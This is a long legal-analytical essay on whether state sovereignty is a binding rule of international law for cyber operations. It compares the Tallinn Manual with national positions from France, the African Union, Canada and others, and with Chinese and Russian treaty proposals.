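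Lahmann (2021), in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, seeks a middle position. He agrees with the sceptics that sovereignty is a principle, but disputes that only the bans on force and intervention follow from it. He argues that international practice reveals further rules derived from sovereignty, which protect a state's territorial integrity and political independence. On this view, a government could agree with Britain that sovereignty is a principle and still hold that some cyber operations short of force or intervention break international law.

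### What governments do and say

Courts can establish that a general rule exists, but how it applies to computers depends largely on states, and here Corn and Taylor have a stronger case. In *Concluding Observations on Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), they point out that the UN expert groups had never described sovereignty as a rule that bars operations below the level of intervention. The 2015 group did adopt a list of voluntary norms, and Corn and Taylor argue that many of these would be superfluous if sovereignty were already a binding rule. This argument has some force, because governments have little reason to adopt voluntary norms that repeat the law. But diplomats often restate legal duties in non-binding documents. Also, the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure is that states should not damage it "contrary to" their obligations under international law, which presupposes that some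 such obligations exist.

For cyberspace, Schmitt and Vihul cite the Dutch foreign ministry's discussions of a draft of Rule 4 with more than fifty states and international organisations in 2015 and 2016, in which none raised a meaningful objection. However, unofficial comments on an expert text are weak evidence of opinio juris, and Britain's position two years later showed that the lack of objections did not mean every state accepted the rule.

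Goldsmith and Loomis looked instead at how states behaved. Between 2007 and 2020, they counted at least sixteen publicly known state-sponsored cyberattacks that caused a loss of functionality and twelve that interfered with governmental functions; some did both. The Tallinn Manual would treat all of these as violations of sovereignty. Goldsmith and Loomis found no case in which the victim complained that the attacker had broken a customary rule of sovereignty. Georgia came closest, after Russia attacked its government websites and servers in 2019. More than twenty countries blamed Russia, and Georgia accused it of violating Georgian sovereignty and "international norms and principles", but according to Goldsmith and Loomis, Georgia did not say that Russia had broken international law.

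Goldsmith and Loomis read Georgia's statement strictly. A government that accuses another of violating its sovereignty may well mean it as a legal complaint, although politicians also use the phrase loosely. The overall pattern of silence is harder to explain away, because the same governments readily describe foreign police operations and border incursions as violations of international law. Some defenders of the manual suggest that victims keep quiet because they conduct similar operations and fear looking hypocritical. Goldsmith and Loomis answer that beliefs that governments keep to themselves cannot create customary law. That is correct, but a victim's silence doesn't prove that it thought the attack was lawful either.

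The other half of their evidence is now dated. In 2021 they found only two states, the Czech Republic and Finland, that clearly endorsed Rule 4 and its commentary, while the Netherlands and Germany partly agreed. Many more governments have since published positions, and most that address the question accept a rule of sovereignty. Opinio juris has therefore changed, but endorsing a rule is easier than accusing a particular attacker of breaking it, because an accusation invites a dispute and scrutiny of the accuser's own operations.

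### How Washington avoids the question

American officials once seemed fairly comfortable with a binding rule on sovereignty. According to Schmitt and Vihul, the Pentagon's lawyers wrote in 1999 that states might well come to regard an unauthorised electronic intrusion as a violation of the victim's sovereignty, perhaps even as equivalent to physical trespass.

In a 2012 speech recounted by Lawfare, the State Department's Legal Adviser, Harold Koh, set out the department's views on how international law applies to cyber operations. He said that states must take the sovereignty of other states into account. Corn and Taylor use similar language, and Schmitt and Vihul think this language defeats Corn and Taylor's case, because sovereignty either binds a state or it doesn't. That doesn't seem to follow, because a government can accept a duty to consider another state's sovereignty without accepting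 a duty never to violate it.

Koh's successor, Brian Egan, went into more detail in 2016. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024) reports that Egan did not consider remote access to a device in another country unlawful in itself, especially when it had little or no effect. He added that an operation could be unlawful in certain circumstances even if it fell short of force. Wright's speech contained a similar sentence. Neither statement implies a sovereignty rule, because each may refer only to intervention. But Wright went on to reject any prohibition beyond the one on intervention, whereas Egan treated "precisely when a non-consensual cyber operation violates the sovereignty of another State" as an open question, which suggests he thought that such an operation could violate sovereignty.

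A few months later, Corn and Taylor cited Egan's speech for the point that states still had to settle "whether and precisely when" such operations violate international law. They added "whether" and left out his reference to violating sovereignty.

The Pentagon was moving toward the same view. On 19 January 2017, its General Counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, issued a memorandum on the law of military cyber operations that addressed sovereignty, among other subjects. The department later restricted the memorandum's circulation, but Schmitt and Vihul thought it reasonable to assume that Corn and Taylor's article reflected the department's position. In 2018 the United States adopted "defend forward", a strategy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, which is often a computer in another country, sometimes one with no part in the dispute.

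Paul Ney, the Pentagon's General Counsel, gave the most quoted American statement in a March 2020 speech. In the published version, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020), Ney thanks Corn among those who helped to prepare it. As Lahmann notes, Ney acknowledged "similarities" with the British view, but his claim was weaker. Wright had said that there is "no such rule", whereas Ney said only that no rule appeared to make "all infringements on sovereignty in cyberspace" unlawful, which is consistent with some infringements being unlawful. Ney also found too little consistent practice to conclude that custom "generally prohibits" non-consensual operations below the level of intervention, but this leaves room for narrower prohibitions.

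Commentators disagree about the position Ney took in the speech. Heller groups the United States with Britain as a state that considers such operations never wrongful. Lahmann thinks Ney agreed with Wright, though more cautiously, and reports that Schmitt saw the speech as a tacit move towards the manual. Goldsmith and Loomis say the United States has neither rejected Rule 4 outright nor embraced it, and their reading fits the speech's wording best. In effect, Ney rejected pure sovereignty and left open whether to accept the effects-based view.

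The American contribution to the UN experts' 2021 compendium kept to Egan's formula. In April 2023 a later General Counsel, Caroline Krass, built on that contribution in another speech to Cyber Command's lawyers, according to the Lieber Institute's *Reflections on the DoD General Counsel's Cyber Law Address* (2023).

The difference between the American and British positions would matter after a destructive attack that coerced nobody. Britain would have to abandon the position it has held since 2018 to call the attack a breach of sovereignty. The United States could say that the attack was one of the circumstances Egan had in mind. Because the American position is vague, the United States can also carry out its own operations without saying where the limit lies. Other governments therefore cannot tell from American statements how much damage, if any, the United States thinks the law forbids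 in operations that fall short of intervention.

### Which argument is stronger

Schmitt and Vihul have the stronger argument on the general question. Corn and Taylor are right only if the minesweeping, the overflights, the channels on Costa Rican land and the abduction of Eichmann each broke some separate rule. That is possible, but the Court and the Security Council explained these wrongs in terms of sovereignty, and in 2015 the Court decided the point on sovereignty alone.

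For cyber operations, the answer depends on what the operation does. If it destroys or permanently disables equipment, the case for illegality is now considerably stronger than the case against, because the operation closely resembles physical sabotage and most published positions support that analogy. The main weakness in the case is that victims have rarely accused anyone of violating their sovereignty. If an operation only enters a system, or alters data without stopping anything from working, the overflight ruling supports illegality, but the long practice of espionage suggests such operations are lawful. Governments that accept the rule disagree about these cases.

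More cases about ships and aircraft are unlikely to settle the question. The most useful evidence would come from a government that identified its attacker, accused it of breaching sovereignty and demanded reparation, and from the attacker's reply. If the accused state pleaded an excuse, it would be accepting that the rule exists. If it replied that international law contains no such rule, it would be applying Britain's argument to a real operation, and other governments would have good reason to say whether they agreed. Most accused states deny carrying out the operation, which is no evidence of what they think the law is.

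## Where do states disagree with the Tallinn Manual about violations of sovereignty?

Most governments that accept sovereignty as a rule start from the Tallinn Manual when deciding what violates it. The manual's test is whether an operation causes harmful effects or interferes with the work of government. Some states think this protects too little, because a foreign agency can enter a network and copy everything on it without doing either. Others would tolerate operations that some of the manual's experts considered unlawful, such as one that forces the victim to reinstall an operating system.

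### Who wrote the manual

Schmitt and Vihul led the work on the 2017 edition with a group of international lawyers they brought together through the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. NATO accredits the centre but does not command it, and the centre's sponsoring states fund it. According to the CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the manual gives only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre, the sponsoring nations or any other state.

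Legally, the manual is a scholarly work. Courts may consult scholars to find out what the law is, but scholars cannot make it, so a government can reject the manual's conclusions without breaking any obligation. The manual is influential largely because it gave detailed answers when hardly any government had published its own. The centre began work on a third edition in 2021 and allowed five years for it, but the positions discussed here respond to the 2017 text.

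### What Rule 4 forbids

Rule 4 is a general ban on violating another state's sovereignty, and the commentary explains what counts as a violation. Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* quotes the two tests the experts proposed for remote operations. The first is "the degree of infringement upon the target State's territorial integrity". The second is whether the operation interferes with "inherently governmental functions" or usurps them by carrying them out in the other state's place. Meeting either test is enough for a violation.

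The experts applied the first test by ranking effects. They agreed that physical damage or injury violates sovereignty. They also agreed that a loss of functionality can do so, but not on how serious it must be. The loss counts if the owner has to repair or replace physical components. Some experts would also have counted a loss that only requires reinstalling the operating system or other essential software. They could not agree on whether anything milder counts, such as planting malware that has not yet done anything, or altering stored data while the system keeps running normally.

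The second test does not require damage. An operation that blocks tax collection or corrupts an electoral roll interferes with a governmental function even if every machine still works. A foreign police force that searches servers without the local state's consent usurps a governmental function. A private company usually performs no such function, so an operation against it has to meet the first test to violate sovereignty.

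The manual covers espionage in a separate rule, under which peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. Rule 4 therefore does not clearly forbid a spy from copying a database without leaving a trace. If the spy's tools crash the server, however, the operation may violate sovereignty, because the damage counts whatever the purpose of the operation.

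### States that object to the intrusion itself

France is the usual example of a state that rejects any threshold of harm. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, an online collection of national positions, attributes to France the view that a state breaches another's sovereignty by "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems. The longer passage it reproduces from France's 2019 paper is harder to interpret. France wrote that "any cyberattack against French digital systems or any effects produced on French territory" by another state's digital means breaches French sovereignty.

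That sentence lists effects as an alternative to a cyberattack, which implies that a cyberattack can breach sovereignty without producing any. This supports the broad reading, that every hostile intrusion is a breach. France also said it would assess the gravity of each breach case by case, but only to choose a response, so a minor breach would still be a breach. However, "cyberattack" is an odd word for quietly copying files, and France wrote elsewhere, less firmly, that cyberattacks "may constitute" a violation. The broad reading is probably right, but a French government that wanted to exempt espionage could find some support in the wording. The passage also covers only operations against France. France did not say there that its own agencies commit the same breach when they enter systems abroad, although a rule of international law would have to apply to them too.

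The African Union has made the plainest statement of pure sovereignty of any government or group of governments. In a common position issued in January 2024, its Peace and Security Council declared that "any unauthorized access by a State into the ICT [information and communications technology] infrastructure" on another state's territory "is unlawful". The rule applies even if the access causes no harm, and it has no exception for spying.

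In a position the UN published in May 2024, Austria repeated the manual's two tests and said that operations causing physical damage or injury "certainly" violate sovereignty. It went beyond the manual by adding that espionage may do so too, including "industrial cyber espionage against corporations". As Just Security points out, this is hard to reconcile with the two tests. A company's trade secrets are not a governmental function, and copying them leaves its computers intact. If such copying violates sovereignty, the reason would seem to be the unauthorised access itself.

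Austria's other example supports the opposite conclusion. In it, a foreign ministry discovers a spying operation and has to shut down its entire system and set up a temporary replacement. Austria said that this "would constitute" a violation, whereas industrial espionage only "may" be one. Someone who holds the manual's effects-based view could accept the ministry example, since the shutdown is a serious loss of functionality and interrupts the work of government. The sentence about industrial espionage does depart from the manual, but Austria did not explain which cases it covers.

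Austria's comments on countermeasures bring it closer to the pure sovereignty view. Austria said that the law of state responsibility cannot justify placing "logic bombs", dormant code that activates later, in another state's networks as a precaution. A state needs a justification only for acts that would otherwise be unlawful, so Austria apparently regards planting the code as unlawful. The manual's experts were divided on whether it is.

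In the 2021 text that CCDCOE reproduces, Brazil found too little state practice and opinio juris to support a new rule "allowing for the violation of State sovereignty" by digital means. Britain starts from the opposite position and asks for clear proof of a prohibition. Brazil concluded that intercepting another state's telecommunications is wrongful, and that operations against information systems abroad "might also" be. Iran's armed forces took a similar view in 2020 of unlawful intrusion into public or private systems.

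Costa Rica accepted that espionage may breach sovereignty in some circumstances. It reasoned that the victim often cannot tell whether an intruder came to read files or to disrupt the system, and that malware left behind remains a threat in either case. This is a good reason for a government to treat every intrusion as dangerous, but a weaker reason to call every intrusion unlawful, because legality usually depends on what a state did rather than on what its victim had reason to fear.

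### States that stay close to the manual

Germany's 2021 position is the most careful version of the effects-based view. Germany "essentially concurs" with the manual on physical harm and, more cautiously, on loss of functionality. On a point that had divided the manual's experts, Germany says that "certain substantial non-physical (i.e. software-related) functional impairments" may also violate sovereignty, but negligible effects do not. A target's status as critical infrastructure or a company of special public interest may indicate a violation but can't establish one, and operations against less important companies may also be violations.

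Other governments' statements in CCDCOE's collection apply similar tests with different emphases. Norway gave the example of malware that encrypts data and makes it unusable "for a substantial period of time", and stated that private infrastructure has the same protection as public infrastructure. The Czech Republic considers whether the damage or disruption has a significant impact on national security, the economy, public health or the environment. Under the Czech approach, the lawfulness of causing an outage depends on how much the country relies on the system as well as on what happened to the machines.

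Japan wrote in 2021 that physical damage or loss of functionality in critical infrastructure "may constitute a violation of sovereignty", but it gave no comparable example for ordinary companies. Italy referred more broadly to operations that produce "harmful effects" on another state's territory, without saying how serious the effects must be.

The Netherlands endorsed Rule 4 "in general" in 2019 and accepted that the precise boundaries were not yet clear. Its summary joined the manual's two tests with "and", as though an operation had to meet both. This was probably a slip, since the rule it was endorsing treats them as alternatives. But it shows how hard it is to extract a shared threshold from these papers, because one word can change the result and governments seldom explain their wording.

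States also disagree about which government functions are protected under the second test, for which the experts required no damage. Norway included police communications, and also protected private bodies that exercise powers delegated by the state. Canada included health care. A state that disabled a private hospital's booking system might therefore violate sovereignty under Canada's list, but might not under a narrower one.

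### States that require more harm

CCDCOE counts Canada among the manual's supporters, but Canada's 2022 position is more permissive than that suggests. Under it, an operation violates sovereignty only if its effects cause significant harm and are "above a level of negligible or de minimis effects". Canada said that an operation that makes the victim reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system is probably not a violation. Some of the manual's experts would have called forcing a reinstall unlawful. Canada also said that cyber espionage does not breach territorial sovereignty.

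The Canadian test is strict in other respects. According to CCDCOE's text, Canada counts unintended consequences as well as intended ones, and a series of small operations can together violate sovereignty even if none would alone. Under this test, blocking access to patient records and thereby endangering patients violates sovereignty even if no equipment is damaged.

New Zealand also accepts the rule, though commentators sometimes count it among the undecided states. It said in 2020 that sovereignty forbids "significant harmful effects manifesting on the territory of another state", but not "every unauthorised intrusion into a foreign ICT system". In its view, states may also take necessary defensive measures with "minimally destructive effects". New Zealand would consider an operation's purpose as well as its effects and target, so it might excuse damage done in defence that it would condemn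 in an attack.

New Zealand openly sets a higher threshold for violations of sovereignty in cyberspace than in the physical world. It wrote that the physical rule keeps out foreign troops, police and aircraft, and did not mention harm. It justified the higher threshold on the grounds that data may have no clear location, one operation may involve several countries, and attacks can arrive without warning. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand's 2025 update kept the passage on unauthorised intrusion but declared that international law governs computers "in the same way" as the physical world. The passage and the declaration are hard to reconcile unless "in the same way" refers to the rules in general and not to their thresholds.

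### States that have not decided

Israel has been the most explicit about leaving the question open. In a 2020 speech, its representative declined to offer "any definitive position for the time being" on whether sovereignty is a rule, and explained that Israel had largely refrained from stating how particular rules apply. He observed that states sometimes target computers abroad for defence, cybersecurity or law enforcement, and that existing law does not make clear whether this violates territorial sovereignty.

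Australia's position is harder to determine. In *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Kułaga (2024) thought Australia's 2017 position seemed similar to Britain's. The 2020 passage in CCDCOE's collection concerns a state's duty to prevent harm from its own territory, not what other states may do there.

Three operations against an ordinary company's servers illustrate how much these positions differ. The entries are inferences from the published wording, on the assumption that the operation affects no governmental function.

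| Position | Copying files and leaving | Forcing reinstallation of an operating system | Destroying equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union, 2024 | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| France, 2019 | Probably a violation | Violation | Violation |
| Austria, 2024 | Possibly a violation | Possibly a violation | Violation |
| Tallinn Manual, 2017 | Not by itself | Experts divided | Violation |
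| Germany, 2021 | Probably not | Possibly, if the impairment is substantial | Violation |
| New Zealand, 2020 and 2025 | No | Depends on the harm and the purpose | Violation if the harm is significant |
| Canada, 2022 | No | Probably not | Violation if the harm is significant |
| Israel, 2020 | No position | No position | No position |

Governments that recognise the rule agree about the last column, except on how much damage a violation requires. They disagree sharply about the first column, which covers most of what intelligence agencies do.

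### How the question fared at the United Nations

States tried to narrow these differences in the UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher name twelve states that argued there for sovereignty as a binding rule of its own: Austria, Brazil, Estonia, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand and Viet Nam. They also cite Nigeria, speaking for the African Group. Other states, such as Israel, warned against using the group's reports to resolve the debate, and they could block any attempt to do so because the reports needed consensus.

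The agreed text repeats the 2013 wording about norms and principles that "flow from sovereignty", which fits both the British view and the African Union's. After more than a decade of discussion, states had still not agreed on whether sovereignty is itself a rule.

According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, states broadly agreed in the group's final report that conduct below the level of force may still be contrary to other principles, such as state sovereignty or non-intervention. Supporters of the rule can point out that this passage lists sovereignty separately from non-intervention, as something that conduct can contravene. Opponents can reply that the passage calls sovereignty a principle and uses only the word "may". The same report records that states held diverse views on sovereignty, so the passage does not settle the point.

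The European Union published a common declaration in 2024, but its members, including France, Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, do not all agree on what violates sovereignty. In July 2026 the EU said the declaration covers a "non-exhaustive set of legal elements". Its statement to the Global Mechanism, EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), lists state sovereignty among the "fundamental principles and rules" that apply in cyberspace, without saying what violates it. A government would have to ask each member state whether it considers espionage unlawful.

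States' positions on the threshold for violating sovereignty changed little at the July 2026 United Nations session. The 33 states that asked for structured discussion of sovereignty did not agree on what the rule forbids. They included France, Austria and Brazil, but also Canada and Germany. Costa Rica told the session that a cyber operation may matter in law if it damages equipment, stops systems from working or interferes with inherently governmental functions. This list is almost the same as the manual's, although Costa Rica had earlier accepted that some espionage may breach sovereignty.

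Israel argued for more caution. Its delegate said that data has no meaningful physical form and moves between countries instantly, and that states should not presume that rules developed for physical domains apply in a similar way. The delegate added that states had worked out the law of the sea, aviation and space only after long deliberation, and that the wide differences between national views were a reason to hesitate before declaring what the law is. Israel had already submitted a comprehensive legal position to the UN's disarmament office.

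### Is custom moving towards pure sovereignty?

Masahiro Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University who also chairs a study group for Japan's defence ministry, makes the strongest claim about where the law is heading. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) argues that customary law "appears to be moving toward pure sovereignty", and that so many states now hold this view that it is hard to see it as anything but the emerging rule. Kurosaki accepts that custom requires consistent practice and opinio juris, including from the states most affected, rather than a majority vote.

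Most of that breadth comes from one document, the African Union's position, which represents 55 members. Without it, the camp consists of France, Austria on one reading of its paper, and a few states with looser wording, such as Brazil and Iran. China's position also mentions unauthorised penetration, but it rests on a different conception of sovereignty. The African Union's position carries more weight than a single state's paper, but it would be wrong to treat it as 55 separately considered opinions on espionage.

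Nigeria, speaking for the African Group in July 2026, said that the common African position reflects a collective perspective, but that stating legal positions "remains the sovereign prerogative of each state". The African Union told the United Nations the same afternoon that its members may continue to develop their own positions, and that some had started to. South Africa called regional papers valuable but not exhaustive and said that its national position was still developing. Algeria fully endorsed the common position. But none of the African delegations that spoke on international law that day repeated its sentence on unauthorised access, even when they listed the principles they considered most important.

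Recent national statements do not show a clear movement either. New Zealand repeated in 2025 that some unauthorised intrusions are lawful, and Costa Rica used the manual's categories in 2026. Thailand and South Korea also published positions in 2025. CADE reports that both affirm sovereignty in cyberspace, which is better evidence that the rule exists than that it has any particular threshold. States increasingly accept sovereignty as a rule, and Kułaga's study of 27 national positions and the African Union's found that most clearly lean towards applying it in cyberspace, with significant minorities at both extremes. The trend towards the strictest form of the rule depends mainly on the African Union's position.

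State practice is the larger problem, because states that spy on each other's networks are not behaving as if entry were forbidden, and victims have rarely complained of a breach of sovereignty even after destructive attacks. Kurosaki replies, citing the *Nicaragua* judgment, that a rule remains intact when a state breaks it and denies having done so. This is true of existing rules, but it does not help to show that a new one has formed, because widespread intrusion followed by denial is poor evidence of a general practice of staying out.

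A better answer for supporters of pure sovereignty is that the rule is not new. If the old prohibition on entering another state's territory without consent already covers computers, they do not need to prove a new practice of restraint in cyberspace. Brazil argues this way, and added in July 2026 that a failure to protest formally against a state's behaviour cannot be taken as acquiescence. But an argument that the law has always been strict does not support the claim that custom is becoming stricter. Its supporters must also answer governments such as Canada and New Zealand, which have said in writing that espionage does not breach the rule.

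Kurosaki also expects more governments to move towards pure sovereignty as they become keener to protect their AI models, but they may prefer to keep their own freedom to spy. The national papers now in preparation should provide better evidence. Mauritius told the July session that it had drafted its position with the African text in mind and was waiting for approval to publish it, while Italy and Estonia were revising theirs. Kurosaki's claim will be much easier to defend if African governments write the ban on unauthorised access into their own papers and European governments start to drop their thresholds of harm.

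## What do China and Russia argue?

China and Russia both defend sovereignty in cyberspace, by which they mainly mean a government's authority over the networks, data and online content in its own country. China also argues that existing law already forbids foreign intrusion into those networks, including espionage, while Russia puts more emphasis on a new treaty. Both are reluctant to discuss how a state may respond when another state attacks its computers, so their strong statements on sovereignty would help a victim less than they appear to.

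### China's papers of 2021

China set out its views in two papers in late 2021, and CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* reproduces the main passages of both. The October paper covers rules for cyberspace in general. The December paper deals only with sovereignty, which China defined as the "internal supremacy and external independence" of states over the infrastructure, organisations, activities, data and information within their territories.

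Most of the December paper concerns a state's supreme authority within its own territory. China divided cyberspace into four layers (physical infrastructure, technical standards, software and content, and users and platforms) and claimed authority for governments in each. China says a government may restrict information that "infringes upon public interests" and prohibit foreign organisations from spreading invented or distorted facts in its territory if these seriously damage its national security.

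Few governments deny that a state may regulate networks in its own territory, but many object to how broadly China applies this principle. At the July 2026 United Nations session, for example, Portugal insisted that states have a binding duty to protect free expression across borders. China also wrote that in practice "all States have extended sovereignty to cyberspace". Britain could agree without changing its position, because a state's power to regulate its own networks doesn't prove that foreign intrusion into them breaks a rule of international law.

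China bases that conclusion on external independence. "No State shall without permission access the ICT infrastructure of another State," it wrote, and none shall use digital means to spy on other states or damage them. It gave mass surveillance and the theft of important data as examples. China's text is stricter than France's paper, which leaves some room to exempt spying, and the African Union's position, which bans unauthorised access without mentioning espionage. However, other governments regularly accuse Chinese agencies of doing what China's text forbids.

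Unlike Britain, China calls sovereignty a "legally binding principle" and says that infringing it is a wrongful act under international law. Its examples of infringement include unauthorised penetration of another state's networks, "causing disruption or damage of relevant infrastructure", and undermining a state's exclusive rights. The damage reads more naturally as a separate example, which would make penetration wrongful even if it causes no damage, and the paper's earlier flat ban on unauthorised access supports this reading. But a lawyer could also read the damage as a condition, so that penetration is wrongful only if it causes damage. China kept some flexibility by adding that particular cases "may require certain contextualization".

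The paper also says that states should not use their technological or economic power to block important network resources and so endanger global supply chains. China gave this complaint much more prominence five years later.

### The position paper of July 2026

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China submitted to the first session of the Global Mechanism, introduces a principle of "digital sovereignty". The ministry's accompanying note, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents this as a further step after China's older principle of cyber sovereignty.

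The paper doesn't define digital sovereignty, but it says that it gives every country the right to choose its own path in developing digital technology, "including AI", and the right to choose which AI technologies, products and services to use. China added that no country should be forced to take sides.

These rights seem aimed mainly at export controls and at pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology. The same part of the paper criticises technological monopoly and "exclusionary arrangements". Xin Yanyan of Fudan University similarly said in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) that the practical value of digital sovereignty lies in dismantling "small yard, high fence" barriers. American officials have used that phrase for strict controls on a small set of technologies.

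A government could still invoke the principle to object to sabotage. If every state may choose its own path in AI, wrecking a training run interferes with the victim state's choice. But China did not say that all such interference is unlawful, and it gave no test for deciding when it is.

The paper is more direct about infrastructure: "No country shall sabotage the critical infrastructure of others through cyber means." China singled out information infrastructure that matters to people's wellbeing and the public interest, naming seven areas: finance, energy, transport, water management, digital government, other public services, and "defense science, technology and industry".

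AI computing is not among the areas China listed, even though the paper discusses AI at length elsewhere. China may have reused an existing list of sectors. The omission doesn't settle whether the ban covers AI computing, because the ban applies to critical infrastructure in general and China introduced the areas as examples, with "particularly" and "in such areas as". China did not explain who decides what is critical. If each state decides for itself, a government could bring its AI data centres under the ban by designating them as critical.

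Defence science, technology and industry is the closest of the seven areas to AI training. It would plausibly cover a computing cluster owned by a military laboratory, or one that a contractor uses to train models for weapons or intelligence work. The case is much weaker for a company that trains a general-purpose model for the public. Such a model may have military uses, but so do many civilian products, and a category that included them all would have no clear limit. The case is stronger if the armed forces have a contract to use the model, though most of the computing may still serve other customers. An attack on the power supply might instead fall under energy, at least if it disrupted the public grid.

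China's 2021 papers prohibit unauthorised access and damage whether or not the target is critical. The 2026 paper neither repeats nor withdraws that prohibition. If China still stands by it, the 2026 list matters less, because corrupting an ordinary company's model files would already infringe sovereignty. Being on the list would make a complaint politically stronger, but China attached no separate legal consequence to being listed.

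### Russia's treaty proposals

Russia has been proposing written rules since at least 2011. That September, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan drafted a code of conduct in the form of a General Assembly resolution (Digital Watch, *International code of conduct for information security (proposal)*, 2011). Later that month, Russia presented a draft treaty at a meeting of security officials in Yekaterinburg (Giles, *Russia's Public Stance on Cyber Information Warfare*, 2012).

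The draft, *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security*, defines "information warfare" to include damaging information systems, undermining political systems and running mass psychological campaigns that destabilise a society. A hostile broadcasting campaign could therefore belong to the same category as destructive malware. States would acknowledge that aggressive information warfare is a crime against international peace and security. Russia also proposed that states refrain from any action aimed at a "complete or partial breach of the integrity" of another state's information space, which comes close to pure sovereignty.

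Russia's 2011 draft also recognised a right of self-defence against aggression in the information space, provided that the victim could reliably locate the source and that the response was appropriate. It said that international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which restricts how the parties to a war may fight, limits the methods of information warfare. Russia now treats the application of these rules to cyberspace as unsettled.

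In May 2023 Russia submitted a new outline, the *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, to the General Assembly. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press-release on the Concept of the UN Convention on International Information Security* (2023) lists Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria as co-sponsors. China was not a sponsor. The outline contains principles that negotiators could turn into a treaty, including each state's right to manage its "information and cultural space" under its own laws. It leaves out self-defence and humanitarian law.

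Russia's proposed treaty has narrower language on sovereignty than China's 2021 paper. It would prohibit using technology "with a view to undermine and infringe upon the sovereignty" of other states, which seems to require a hostile purpose. The treaty lists using another state's information resources without approval as a threat, but its proposed duties include no matching prohibition. A spy who only copies files would break the rule in China's paper but might not violate Russia's treaty.

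In its unofficial English translation, Russia's version protects critical infrastructure more strongly than the voluntary UN norm of 2015. The UN norm covers intentional damage to critical infrastructure only if it also breaks some other legal obligation. Under Russia's version, states should not support activities that contradict their obligations, or that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or that otherwise impede its use, so intentional damage would be enough by itself. The change may be an accident of translation. Russia also did not define critical infrastructure, so its text leaves the status of AI data centres as uncertain as China's does.

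Western critics have objected mainly to the treatment of content as a threat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention* favors an alternative with "a freer vision of internet governance". The objection is fair, since Russia's list of threats includes information that harms a society's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". Including such information makes agreement less likely even on sabotage, because governments that would accept a ban on damaging power stations will not accept that foreign news is a related threat.

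If states need a treaty to prohibit infringements of sovereignty by cyber means, perhaps existing law doesn't prohibit them. Russia says its concept reflects how "universally recognized principles of international law" apply to technology, which would make the treaty partly a restatement of existing law. China says sovereignty is already binding and seeks new instruments in addition. Britain could find a treaty easier to accept in principle than China's claim about current law, because Britain has asked for any prohibition to be clearly established in custom or in a treaty.

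### Why Russia says existing law does not apply automatically

According to *There and Back Again* (Lumiste, 2023), Russia accepts that the UN Charter and the general principles of international law apply in cyberspace, but denies that states can simply extend specialised bodies of law, such as humanitarian law, to it. In December 2022, the Russian delegation told the UN working group that most states rejected the "full and automatic applicability" of existing law.

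Russia repeated the point in July 2026, when it told the United Nations session that the "unique technical and legal characteristics" of the digital world rule out automatic and full application. Its main evidence was the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia initiated and which 78 countries had signed since it opened for signature in October 2025. Russia called this proof that states want global treaties for the digital world, and said the next one should deal with conflicts between states. NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association that took part in an informal meeting before the session, likewise described progress towards binding obligations as the Global Mechanism's most important function.

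Iran drew a stronger conclusion from the same treaty. Its delegate argued that states would not have needed to negotiate a convention on cybercrime if existing law had been enough. But states often write treaties to add detail or organise cooperation in areas where law already exists. The convention shows that governments wanted better tools against criminals. It is weak evidence that a rule such as non-intervention does not apply to cyber operations.

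Kiribati, which attended the three years of negotiations, made a more practical objection. Its three delegates had devoted nearly all their time and effort to the process, and at the end "our networks at home were not one day better defended". Like Tonga, Kiribati wanted small states to master the existing law first, though it did not oppose new obligations outright. Ireland thought any gaps were in states' shared understanding, not in the law itself.

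More governments share Russia's doubt about applying physical-world rules to computers than share its conclusion that a new treaty is needed. Israel has the same doubt but firmly opposes a new treaty. A government can believe that old rules need adjustment and still prefer to adjust them through interpretation.

Lumiste attributes Russia's preference for a treaty partly to Russian legal doctrine, which treats states as the makers of international law and ranks treaties above custom. The Russian constitution gives treaties priority over conflicting domestic statutes but has no such provision for customary rules. A treaty also binds a state only to what that state has explicitly accepted, whereas custom can form through the practice and statements of other states.

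She also thinks Russia is seeking an advantage. Tsarist Russia promoted limits on weapons partly to restrain better-armed neighbours, and in 1949 the Soviet Union used the negotiations on the Geneva Conventions to shame Western governments while resisting outside supervision. These precedents can't prove what Russian diplomats intend today, but her comparison with autonomous weapons is better evidence. In November 2023 Russia voted against a UN resolution on them, and it has opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Autonomous weapons are also a new and unusual technology, so novelty alone doesn't explain why Russia considers existing law adequate for them but not for cyber operations.

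### The fear of militarising cyberspace

In its October 2021 paper, China asks states to handle the law of armed conflict and *jus ad bellum* "with prudence". *Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force, including in self-defence. China says this prudence is needed to prevent escalation and avoid "turning cyberspace into a new battlefield". But in its December paper, China recognises a right to take lawful and reasonable defensive measures within the framework of the UN Charter, which contains the right of self-defence. A 2022 opinion article in the state-owned China Daily went much further than the government, arguing that states should recognise even preventive self-defence against cyberattacks as legitimate.

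Cuba explained the worry about self-defence most clearly at the 2026 session. If the law equates a cyberattack with a military attack, the victim may invoke Article 51 and respond with force. Since the origin of an attack is hard to establish and easy to manipulate, states could go to war over an incident that nobody has reliably traced. Cuba's solution is to deny that a cyber operation can be an armed attack, because it lacks the physical characteristics of one. China and Russia have not gone that far in their papers.

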